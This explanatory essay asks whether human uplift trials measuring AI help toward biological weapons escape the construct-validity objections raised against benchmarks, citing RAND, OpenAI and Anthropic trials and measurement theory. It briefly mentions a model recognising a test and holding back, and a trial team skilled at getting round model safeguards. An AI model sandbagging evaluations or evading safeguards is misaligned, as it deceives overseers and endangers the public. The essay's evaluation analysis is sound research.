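# Whether human uplift trials escape the construct validity problems of proxy tests

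## What is an uplift trial, and which objection is it meant to answer?

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have access to an AI system with people who do not, on the same task. Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with the system and what that person would have achieved with the tools they already had. Researchers have run such trials on programming, legal work and customer service. The highest-stakes trials concern biological weapons and other means of killing large numbers of people. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, want to know before releasing a model whether it would help somebody make such a weapon.

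The usual test, a benchmark, is cheaper and involves no volunteers. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers. Suppose a model answers most of a set of hard virology questions correctly. Its developer may take the score as a warning that the model could help a would-be attacker. Critics reply that the score measures something else, perhaps knowledge of virology or skill at taking exams, and not how much the model adds to a person's ability to cause mass harm. They call this a problem of construct validity, a term borrowed from psychologists, who were having the same argument about their own tests in the 1950s.

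### Construct validity

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s, while working out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then wrote the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They began with the easy case, such as an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks to predict who will be a good worker. He can check later whether the high scorers turned out to be good workers. Later performance is his criterion, and the validity of the test is its correlation with that criterion. In another fairly easy case, the test is a sample of the thing that matters, as when a spelling test samples the words a pupil ought to know.

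Construct validity applies when neither route is open, because the tester "has no definite criterion measure" of the quality and must rely on indirect measures. The quality is then a construct, an attribute that the tester postulates but cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl used proneness to anxiety as their example. Suppose scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also track friends' ratings of tenseness, and have almost no relation to social class or career aims, the ambition reading becomes hard to maintain. The case for the test depends on the whole pattern of results rather than any single one, and on a theory of anxiety that predicts both the correlations found and the absence of others.

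Forty years later, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. A virology quiz may be excellent evidence of what a model knows about viruses but poor evidence of danger. Messick also named two ways an interpretation can go wrong. A test can leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can reflect things unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). A quiz about weapons-related biology that ignores laboratory skill underrepresents the construct. If the answers were in the model's training data, construct-irrelevant variance also inflates the score. Messick explicitly extended the warning to realistic simulations and work samples, which people tend to trust because they look like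 the real thing.

A separate tradition, which goes back to the social scientist Donald Campbell, asks about experiments where the psychologists asked about tests. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) distinguish four kinds of validity. Put in terms of an uplift trial, they come to these questions:

- Statistical conclusion validity: do access to the AI system and success at the task really go together, or could the pattern be noise?
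- Internal validity: did the access cause the difference within the study?
- Construct validity: do the participants, the AI system, the task and the scores correspond to what they are supposed to represent?
- External validity: would the effect hold for other people, settings, tasks and times?

Construct validity is broader here than in a discussion of exams because it covers the people and the conditions as well as the score. In practice, it is also hard to separate from external validity. If students take part in place of attackers, some readers will call that a mismatch with the construct and others a problem of generalisation. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials, classifies it as a problem of external validity. The paper also notes that economists adopted much of Campbell's scheme but largely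 dropped the term "construct validity". That may help explain why a well-randomised experiment can be mistaken for a complete answer to a question about measurement.

### The case against benchmarks

The idea reached AI through work on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that many of the harms caused by scoring systems already used in American courts and school districts arise from mismatches between a construct and its operationalisation, the observable thing that stands in for it. One tool assigns defendants a risk of reoffending, but its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests depend on the police as well as on the person arrested, so it is a mistake to read a forecast of arrests as a forecast of crime. Jacobs and Wallach proposed stating the assumptions that link the construct to its operationalisation and then testing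 them.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, applied the same criticism to the best-known benchmarks of the day. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, had come to serve as measures of general progress in vision and language understanding. The title alludes to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything, with one room for carrots and another for tall things. Raji and colleagues argued that the exercises in a "general" benchmark are about as haphazard, because developers assembled what was easy to get and had no theory of the ability they meant to measure. They objected to claims broader than the task, and so did not criticise narrower benchmarks. A speech recognition test made of recorded speech, for example, is close to the job that users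 want done.

Both papers argue from a few examples, so neither shows how common the fault is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question with a systematic review. The team started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers went through these and kept 445, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers coded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which task and score it used, and what its authors concluded.

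About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% drew their items only from readily available data, and another 27% did so in part. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. As the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, this leaves many of the reported differences without the analysis that a strong claim needs, though it does not mean the differences are noise.

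The coding involved judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged .52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the percentages should be treated as approximate. The review also covers language-model benchmarks of every kind, from reasoning to computer code, so it doesn't show how tests of biological risk in particular would fare. It does show that the rest of the field doesn't routinely meet the standard that critics apply to those tests.

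One of the clearest statements of the objection as it applies to biological risk comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and evaluates AI models for biological risk. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an undated SecureBio post apparently by its researcher Jasper Götting, summarises the critics' argument that benchmarks miss the obstacles malicious people meet in practice, so only studies of success in a real laboratory will show what AI changes. The post accepts much of this. It grants that a multiple-choice test on textbook biology measures something, but says that how the score relates to potential harm is poorly understood. Scores can also be too high or too low for other reasons. Leaked answers inflate them. Poor elicitation, which means failing to draw out everything the model can do, lowers them, and a model that recognises the test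 and holds back might lower them too.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial changes what testers observe. They no longer ask what the model knows. They watch what people manage to do with it.

The investigators begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. They use it to choose a task and the type of participant to recruit. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials, six of them mainly about biology, with the people who ran them. The smallest trial had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Most participants came through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches, so they were largely the people the researchers could reach.

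Next, the researchers randomly assign each participant or team to a group. Random assignment tends to balance the groups in skill, motivation and other traits, including unrecorded ones. If the trial ran as planned, a difference in the groups' results that is too large for chance to explain is therefore evidence that the AI system caused it.

In an uplift trial, one group receives the AI system, normally along with the internet, and the control group usually has the internet alone. Both groups need the internet because the trial is meant to measure what AI adds. In an early classroom exercise, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about biological threats, but there was no control group. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) counted this as a critical gap. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether a search engine would have served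 the students equally well.

The choice of control also determines what "uplift" means in a trial. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed that programmers had automatic code completion long before AI assistants, so any measured gain is a gain over a particular older tool. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. If it performs as well alone as with a human partner, the participants were probably just passing on its output.

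Both groups then attempt the same task, ideally for the same length of time, and graders score the results. It is good practice to keep the graders blind to which group produced which work, so that their opinion of AI cannot affect the scores. Participants, however, know when they are using a chatbot, and may work harder or give up sooner because of what they expect from it.

Finally the investigators compare the scores. When the outcome is success or failure, a common summary is the risk ratio, the success rate of the AI group divided by that of the control group:

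Risk ratio = (share of the AI group who succeed) ÷ (share of the control group who succeed)

A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio is 1.5 if 30% succeed with AI and 20% without, but also if 3% succeed with AI and 2% without, so readers also need the underlying rates. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this kind of ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, partly because it allows comparison between studies that score different things. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the AI system has given people a wholly new ability.

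In a small trial that flag could easily be false. Suppose each group has 20 people and a true success rate of 2%, so that AI makes no difference. There is still about a 22% chance that at least one person in the AI group succeeds and no one in the control group does, which would be reported as infinite uplift.

### Why no trial measures the real outcome

Only asking participants to make a real weapon would settle the argument about construct validity, and nobody may set that task. A participant who succeeded would have created the danger that the study was supposed to assess, and one who nearly succeeded would have learned most of what is needed. Vaccaro and colleagues say that ethics and security require researchers to use proxy tasks instead, which approximate the capability of interest without causing harm.

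The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also rules out any experiment that counts a usable weapon as a success. Member states undertake never to develop, produce or acquire biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them, and to prohibit such activity on their territory. The treaty does allow protective research, such as work on vaccines.

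Researchers can't rely on the historical record either. Biological attacks are very rare, and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest in modern American history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). The article noted that well-informed people still disagreed about how worried to be because no AI-enabled attack had taken place. This is a severe form of Cronbach and Meehl's hard case. The employer with the wooden blocks could wait to see who became a good worker, but researchers have no AI-enabled attack to compare their results with, and everybody hopes they never will.

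Every uplift trial about weapons therefore uses a surrogate task, a permitted exercise that replaces the forbidden one. Participants may write a plan that experts grade, answer questions, or carry out harmless laboratory work.

### An appeal from both sides

Sceptics and defenders of biorisk testing would settle their dispute with the same kind of evidence. Peppin and colleagues made the sceptical case in a December 2024 review of the published evidence. They judged that the models of that time posed no immediate risk, that much of the research was speculative, and that its methods were immature. They argued that access to information is only an early stage of an attack, and they knew of no study that had connected it to the later stages. They asked for precise threat models, analysis of the whole chain from intention to release, and empirical assessments with clear controls and high ecological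 validity, which means close resemblance to real conditions. In their view, governments should not rely on assessments that lack these qualities, let alone mandate them.

SecureBio defends benchmarks but ranks uplift trials above them in its four-tier hierarchy of evidence. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom. They are easy to make and got the field started, but they will not persuade a sceptic. Benchmarks and similar tests of the model alone come next, followed by uplift trials in real laboratories. Actual attacks or near misses are at the top, but even these might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have done it without AI.

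The main defence of benchmarks is that they cost less and take less time than uplift trials. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun on each new model, whereas an uplift trial large enough to be informative costs millions and might happen once a year. A benchmark can also help rule out a danger if a model does badly on it after a serious effort to elicit its best performance. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development and uplift trials to clinical trials, and suggests that a few good trials could show which benchmarks to trust. It argues that critics who dismiss benchmarks altogether are asking for evidence of a quality that nobody can supply as fast as new models appear.

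That is a fair answer to the demand that everyone wait for trials, but it does less to show that trials deserve their higher rank. The post itself qualifies that ranking with the words "done correctly". According to the post, whether a trial is done correctly depends on the number and kind of participants, the difficulty of the task and its closeness to actual harm, the length of the trial, and whether the control group can be kept away from AI. If one of these is slightly wrong, readers may take a result to mean "no risk" when the design could not have detected the risk. Several of these conditions are themselves questions of construct validity.

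The sceptics ask for both clear controls and ecological validity, which are hard to combine. Clear controls require a short, closed task that every participant attempts under the same conditions, while ecological validity requires a long, open-ended task with many possible routes and a good deal of improvisation. Paskov and colleagues found this tension throughout their interviews. One expert, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, worried about whether its simulated environment was close enough to the real one: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that a study has to pick one pathway to harm, so a finding of no uplift on that pathway doesn't rule out uplift on others.

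The people who run uplift trials are making these complaints about their own trials, and critics make the same ones about benchmarks. Having people use the model and comparing them with a control group does remove the gap between what a model knows and what somebody can do with it. But the participants are still doing a task that researchers chose because it was safe. Success at that task may tell us nothing about the task the researchers could not set, in which case the objection to benchmarks applies to the trials too.

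## What does random assignment settle, and what does it leave open?

An uplift trial removes some of the doubts that critics raise about benchmarks and leaves others in place. Listing every step between a model's score and real harm helps show which. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the measurement theorist Michael Kane made this the first half of validation: anyone who wants to use a score sets out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the test responses to the conclusion. Kane called this the interpretation/use argument. The second half is to judge whether the argument is coherent and complete, and whether each inference in it is plausible.

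The primer *Validation of educational assessments* explains the four main inferences in Kane's scheme. For example, a trainee surgeon might stitch a practice pad in front of an examiner. The examiner's mark may not reflect how well she stitched. A few attempts may not show how well she usually performs on the pad. The pad may be a poor guide to how she would stitch a patient, and even if she stitches patients well, she may not be ready to work alone. Evidence on one of these points doesn't settle the others.

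### From a score to a weapon

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same scheme to machine learning, where evaluators use a model's results on a set of benchmarks to infer its performance on the task they stand for. The argument has more steps for biological weapons because a person has to use the model.

| Step in the argument | Benchmark | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers questions about the relevant science correctly | Tested | Not needed |
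| A person can use the answers | Assumed | Tested on the surrogate task |
| The person does better than with a search engine | Assumed | Tested against the control group |
| Success at the surrogate task implies success at making the weapon | Assumed | Assumed |
| The participants resemble attackers | No participants | Assumed |

The trial fills in the middle of the argument, on which benchmarks provide no evidence, and that is a real gain.

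*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes evidence that extends an earlier result from evidence that replaces it. A trial of one model replaces the benchmark, which is why the first row is marked "Not needed". Researchers who have watched people use the model no longer have to infer from its quiz score that it would help them. But the trial doesn't show that the quiz score predicts help, because a single model supplies only one score and one measurement of uplift. SecureBio suggests that a few good trials could show which benchmarks to trust, but this would require trials of several models with different scores.

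Strong evidence in the middle of an argument doesn't make up for weak evidence at the end. Reynolds quotes Kane's version of the proverb: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link." He adds that this assumes the links join, and studies by different teams often don't. In his invented example, one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. A second finds that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. Together, these results don't show that the finished memos are sound. If the tool overlooks a decisive case on 20% of requests and nobody checks for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both studies are correct.

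Results from a planning trial could likewise fail to predict results in a laboratory trial. If graders reward completeness, while the laboratory work depends mostly on manual skill, we can infer little from better plans about who would get further in the laboratory.

### What the experiment identifies

Effects in randomised trials are usually defined using the potential-outcomes framework. Each participant *i* has two potential outcomes: *Y*ᵢ(1), the result that person would get with the AI system, and *Y*ᵢ(0), the result they would get without it. If the outcome is success or failure, each equals 1 for success and 0 for failure.

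Effect on participant *i* = *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)

Average effect = average of *Y*ᵢ(1) over all participants − average of *Y*ᵢ(0) over all participants

Each participant attempts the task either with the system or without it, so nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the averages, because each group is a fair sample of everyone in the trial. The success rate in the AI group estimates what the rate would have been if all the participants had had access to AI, and the control group's rate estimates what it would have been if none had. The difference between the two rates estimates the average effect, and dividing one by the other estimates the risk ratio.

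Random assignment doesn't show how AI affects each participant. Suppose 40 of 200 participants would succeed without AI and 60 with it. AI might help 20 people and harm nobody, or it might help 50 and mislead 30 who would otherwise have succeeded. The success rates are the same in both cases, so even a very large trial can't tell the cases apart by success rates alone.

The average effect defined this way is specific to the outcome the researchers scored (*Y*), the people who enrolled (indexed by *i*) and the tools the control group had (0). A different task, group of people or control condition has its own average effect, which the trial did not estimate.

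The same goes for the 1, which stands for a particular AI system used in a particular way. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security of how much the method of use can matter. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning software that supplies it with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Those were tests of a model alone, but a human trial can also underestimate uplift if an attacker finds a better way to use the system than the participants did.

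Researchers must also decide what to call the thing they varied and the thing that changed. *Three Faces of Validity* (2021), a blog post about a draft paper, illustrates this with coffee. To test whether caffeine after dinner disrupts students' sleep, an experimenter serves 20 ounces of a particular dark roast in a white cup at 7 p.m. Suppose the control group drinks nothing and sleeps better. Random assignment supports the conclusion that the evening drink disrupted sleep. It doesn't show that the caffeine did, because 20 ounces of any liquid might wake people up. The finished paper, *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025), argues that the methodological movement that made randomised and similar designs standard in social science has neglected assumptions about construct and external validity, and so undermines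 its own aim of understanding causes.

In an uplift trial, the corresponding labels are "access to AI" for the treatment and "ability to cause mass harm" for the outcome. The first label is usually fairly safe to apply, so the dispute is over whether what the trial measures justifies the second.

### A thousand would-be attackers

A hypothetical example shows how much the step from the task to the weapon can matter. Suppose 1,000 people set out to make a weapon, and all of them must pass a certain laboratory stage before they can continue. Without AI, 100 of them pass, and with AI, 200 do. A perfect trial of this stage, with real attackers as participants and no sampling error, would give a risk ratio of 2.

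Suppose also that, without AI, 2% of those who pass complete everything else, so that two people succeed. The number who succeed with AI depends on what happens after the stage the trial covered.

| After the laboratory stage | Pass the stage, without and with AI | Complete the weapon, without and with AI | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of those who pass complete the rest, with or without AI | 100 and 200 | 2 and 4 | 2 |
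| Only people who needed no help to pass can complete the rest | 100 and 200 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| AI also raises the later completion rate to 6% | 100 and 200 | 2 and 12 | 6 |

The trial result is the same in every row, but depending on what happens later, AI leaves the number of completed weapons unchanged, doubles it, or multiplies it by six.

All of these cases are plausible. Without AI, passing the stage may be a sign of general competence, because only competent people get through it. An assistant might talk a novice through the stage without giving him that competence, and he could then fail at the next obstacle. But he would still have the assistant at that point, and it may be just as useful there.

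The arithmetic has a simple general form. Let *A* stand for having AI access, *S* for passing the stage and *W* for completing the weapon:

P(*W* given *A*) = P(*S* given *A*) × P(*W* given *S* and *A*)

The trial estimates the first factor on the right. The second is the chance that somebody who passed with AI completes the rest. An analyst may have only a general estimate of how often people complete the rest after passing. According to Reynolds, who sets out a more general version of the formula, the analyst can use that estimate if, among people who pass, the chance of completing the rest doesn't depend on whether they had AI. Otherwise the result would be right only if the errors happened to cancel out. The condition fails in opposite directions in the second and third rows of the table.

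A null result can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 people pass the laboratory stage with or without AI, but AI raises the later completion rate from 2% to 6%. The ratio measured in the trial would be 1, even though the number of completed weapons would triple from two to six.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) requires that success at a proxy task be necessary for success at the dangerous task before failure at the proxy can count as evidence of safety. The example meets this condition because everyone has to pass the laboratory stage. If nobody could pass it even with AI, nobody could make the weapon. But the condition only supports a conclusion from outright failure. When most people say that a trial found no uplift, they mean that it found no difference between the groups, and the condition doesn't support a conclusion from that.

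### What practitioners say about their own trials

The interview study by Paskov and colleagues shows where people who run uplift trials see such gaps. The team approached 53 people and, in July and August 2025, interviewed the 16 who agreed. Two researchers coded each transcript, and the team sorted the difficulties into nine challenges, marking each with the kind of validity it mainly threatens. The team revised its paper in May 2026.

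| Challenge | Validity threatened |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some of the pathways to the outcome | Construct |
| The control group's ordinary tools already contain AI | Construct |
| The people of interest are hard or impossible to recruit | External |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI, and that skill grows | Internal and external |
| The model changes during the study | Construct and internal |
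| Participants pass on what AI told them, or the control group uses AI secretly | Internal |
| Participants know that they have AI and act on what they expect of it | Internal and external |
| Secrecy keeps details of the method out of published reports | External |
| Results age as models, users and alternatives change | External |

Two authors did the marking separately, and a third settled disagreements. The paper presents the result as an aid to interpretation, not an objective classification. Only one of the experts worked for an AI company, and nearly all were based in the United States. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they can't show how much each problem has distorted any published result.

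A trial can cover only a few of the routes an attacker could take. The threat model behind it is often vague, which makes it hard to say what the chosen task is supposed to represent. Paskov and colleagues regard a narrow task as defensible if the researchers state the restrictions plainly and fit the task to their research question. The experts suggested that, before the trial starts, researchers ask specialists and decision-makers how good a proxy the task is and record what each possible result would imply. They also favoured scoring the parts of a long task separately.

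Separate scores for each stage would help with the problem in the example of the 1,000 attackers. If participants attempted two harmless stages in a row, researchers could see whether people who passed the first with AI did as well at the second as people who passed the first without AI. That would test the independence assumption for one more step, but not for the steps that nobody is allowed to test.

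The paper also rates how specific each challenge is to language models. It puts pathway coverage in the mildest category, for problems that are familiar from earlier trials and that standard remedies can still largely handle. This seems reasonable across all the studies covered in the interviews, which included software engineering and medicine. A team that studies programmers, for example, can check its short exercise against real projects. For weapons the rating seems too mild, because the most obvious remedy is to measure the real outcome at least some of the time, and a weapons study cannot do that.

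Some trials limit the control group to basic internet search, while others provide human experts or different software. This choice affects measured uplift when ordinary tools contain AI. Suppose 30% of people succeed with a new AI system, 20% with a plain search engine and 25% with a search engine that writes AI summaries. Uplift, as a ratio of success rates, is then 1.5 against the plain search engine and 1.2 against the one with summaries. Both figures are correct, but the first measures what AI as a whole has added, and the second measures what the new system adds to the tools people already have.

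Secret use of AI by the control group is a separate problem, because the control condition is then no longer the one the researchers chose. One expert contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. If a fifth of a control group meant to have only plain search used the new system and got its full benefit, the group's success rate would rise from 20% to 22%, and the measured ratio would fall from 1.5 to about 1.36. Monitoring or locked-down computers can reduce this failure of internal validity, but they wouldn't help a team decide whether plain search was the right comparison.

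Updating the comparison from trial to trial can hide a large overall change behind a series of small ones, which one expert called a "boiling frog" problem. If three successive systems each give an uplift of 1.3 over the one before, no single trial looks alarming, yet the last system gives an uplift of about 2.2 over the original tools. The experts wanted researchers to state which earlier tool or way of working the AI system displaces, so that readers can tell whether a trial measured uplift over the previous system or over the original tools.

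Changes to the model during the study are the only challenge that Paskov and colleagues put in the category most specific to language models. A drug stays the same through a trial, but a company may alter a chatbot's instructions, tools or safety filters at any time without telling anyone. An expert designing a cybersecurity trial had noticed that the public models could run code and install software. Later, what was nominally the same model began to refuse more often, and the team had no access to the earlier version. The expert said that over a three-month study "you're comparing apples and oranges".

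If participants use different versions of a model at the same time, they receive different treatments, and internal validity suffers. If everyone's version changes on the same day of a three-month study, the comparison between the groups may still be sound, but it measures the effect of three months' access to a changing service. A report that attributes this effect to a single model would mislabel it. Version changes are more likely in longer studies, but critics want longer and more realistic tasks.

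One possible remedy the paper lists is for developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version of the model for the length of the trial. That would make the label accurate, but the trial still wouldn't show how well people would do with this model after a few more years of learning to use AI. One expert said people often confuse that question with the one a trial answers.

### Construct validity or external validity?

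Vaccaro and colleagues call the gap between a proxy task and the real one an "unavoidable" problem of external validity. Paskov and colleagues describe much the same gap, but they put the choice of tasks and measures under construct validity. Authorities support both classifications.

Definitions of external validity differ on whether it covers generalising to other outcomes. EGAP's guide for social science experimenters, *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, quotes Shadish, Cook and Campbell, who ask whether a causal relationship holds "over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes". *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) also includes outcomes among its four dimensions, alongside populations, treatments and contexts. On this view, going from a laboratory exercise to a weapon means generalising to another outcome. In the Incidental Economist's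 *Methods*, external validity covers other settings, populations and times, while construct validity covers which aspect of the treatment produced the change and which aspect of the outcome changed. The definitions that Paskov and colleagues give allow both readings, because they treat measures that capture only some of the relevant pathways as a threat to construct validity but include generalisation to other outcomes under external validity.

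Classifying the surrogate-task gap as a problem of external validity or construct validity changes what a researcher may claim, but not the trial's results. In a 2023 version of their paper, Esterling and colleagues explain that assumptions about construct validity allow a researcher to name the cause and the outcome, while assumptions about external validity allow her to name the conditions under which the cause has its effect. If the gap is only a matter of external validity, a team may say that it measured uplift in making weapons, among these volunteers and in this setting, and add a caution about other cases. If the gap is a matter of construct validity, the team measured uplift in a laboratory exercise and needs further evidence to call it uplift in making weapons.

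The label also affects what people do next. People worried about external validity have reason to repeat the trial with other participants in other places. Repeating the laboratory stage in ten countries would show whether the ratio of 2 holds up, but it would not help decide between the rows of the table. If the worry is construct validity, it makes more sense to vary the task and work out which abilities the task and the weapon both require. Paskov and colleagues consider this question logically prior to whether the experiment identifies a cause. Their label is more useful for trials about weapons because it keeps people questioning how the claim is worded.

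The usual methods for generalising an effect can be rigorous, but they are not available for the step from the exercise to the weapon. Reynolds notes formal results that establish when researchers can carry a causal effect from one setting to another, by combining experiments in the first setting with observations from the second. A team that doubts its volunteers are representative can at least recruit a wider range of them and see whether the effect changes. Generalising from the exercise to the weapon would require observations of attempts to make weapons, with and without AI, and nobody has them.

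## What does a trial measure when experts grade written plans?

A written plan is the easiest surrogate task to arrange. Participants receive a scenario and have hours, days or weeks to describe how they would carry out a hypothetical attack, or one part of it, such as acquiring the weapon. Specialists then score the plans, usually against a rubric that lists what a good answer contains and the points for each item. Plans can cover stages of an attack that laboratory exercises are not allowed to include, and participants don't have to handle anything dangerous. But because nobody carries out the plans, the result depends on experts' judgment of the text.

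RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published trials of this kind. Compared with participants who worked without AI, those who used it scored slightly lower in RAND's trial, slightly higher in OpenAI's, and more than twice as high in Anthropic's. The models in the first two trials are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

### RAND's red teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest of these trials, run at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Forty-five researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, played the attackers in cells of three. The main experiment used twelve cells, each meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. The study team wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult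 to a private military company, and gave each scenario to three cells. One of the three had only the internet, while the other two also had AI assistants. The team gave those two cells different assistants and did not name either one. Each cell had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

Eight adjudicators scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four rated biological feasibility, and four with a security background rated operational feasibility. They submitted their scores, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest score for each plan, and then scored the plans again. The team calculated each plan's viability score as the geometric mean of its two ratings (the square root of their product).

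The internet-only cells averaged 3.52 and the cells with AI averaged 3.30. This difference of 0.22 points could easily be chance. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about 64% of the time. Scores for the four internet-only cells ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. The team estimated that the study could have detected a difference of about one point, and would have needed ten times as many cells to detect one of 0.22. No plan reached 7, where the satisfactory range began.

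Three extra cells give some idea of why the scores varied so much. Two, whose members knew little about biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25 even with AI. The third, made up of people skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells. But this cell finished late, only four experts marked its plan, and the plan was left out of the adjudicators' discussion, which was associated with an average drop of more than half a point for the others. With a similar drop, it would have come second. Judging from the chat logs and interviews, the cell's biology score also seemed to come from careful reading of published research rather than from the model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a cell seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

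Both assistants had their safeguards on. Members of several cells complained that one assistant refused detailed questions, and they went back to ordinary search. The trial therefore measured what the models of summer 2023 added with safeguards on, and it can't show what they would have added without them.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to RAND's summary that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, because the study had only looked at whether they help people write a plan. He made the same objection to OpenAI's claim to have measured "biological threat creation accuracy". In both cases the experiment may be sound but is described as measuring more than it did, which is a problem of construct validity in the sense used in the previous section.

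### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out in the same month as the RAND report. Its 100 participants worked alone. Fifty had doctorates and professional laboratory experience in biology, and the other 50 were at student level, with at least one university course in the subject. In each group, half had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. The doctorate holders with GPT-4 used a version that would answer dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one.

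Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. Participants had five supervised hours and typically needed about three. Gryphon sensibly based each task on a different agent to avoid teaching anyone a complete route to a weapon. As a result, participants didn't have to make the parts of a plan fit together, whereas RAND's cells did.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy (including all the key steps) and 0.82 higher for completeness (including the details those steps require). The students gained 0.25 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons, an adjustment that critics disputed. The answers were no more inventive with GPT-4, and people did not finish faster.

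The completeness score was supposed to capture whether a written answer included "all tacit information needed to complete key steps", which is odd because tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An answer may well contain useful practical tips, but a grader learns little from them about whether the writer could carry out the step. OpenAI listed as one of the study's limits that the tasks tested access to information, not physical work.

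### Anthropic's acquisition trials

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has repeated the exercise with successive models. In the design described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares AI companies, the groups had 8 to 10 participants, hired through SepalAI and Mercor. The same source says that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that followed the key steps of acquisition.

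People with access to the Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than earlier models, meaning that the average score with the model was about two and a half times the average without it. In a separate exercise, experts probed the models directly, and both still made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", according to Anthropic as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site.

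Anthropic's tests in 2026 kept the written format but changed some of the tasks. *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from that year, describes a trial in which participants wrote a virology protocol, a set of instructions for laboratory work. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete one. The higher average for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5 is the opposite of what we would see if each new model helped more. Opus 4.6 may have been less useful for this task, or the difference may be due to the participants or chance. In another trial, about a catastrophic biological scenario, the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

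In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a September 2026 report on actual misuse of its models, Anthropic wrote that controlled testing provides "only ambiguous evidence of dangerous biological uses of AI". One case involved a working scientist who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about research that could also be used to cause harm. Anthropic judged that the models the scientist used, which were among its weaker ones, had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.

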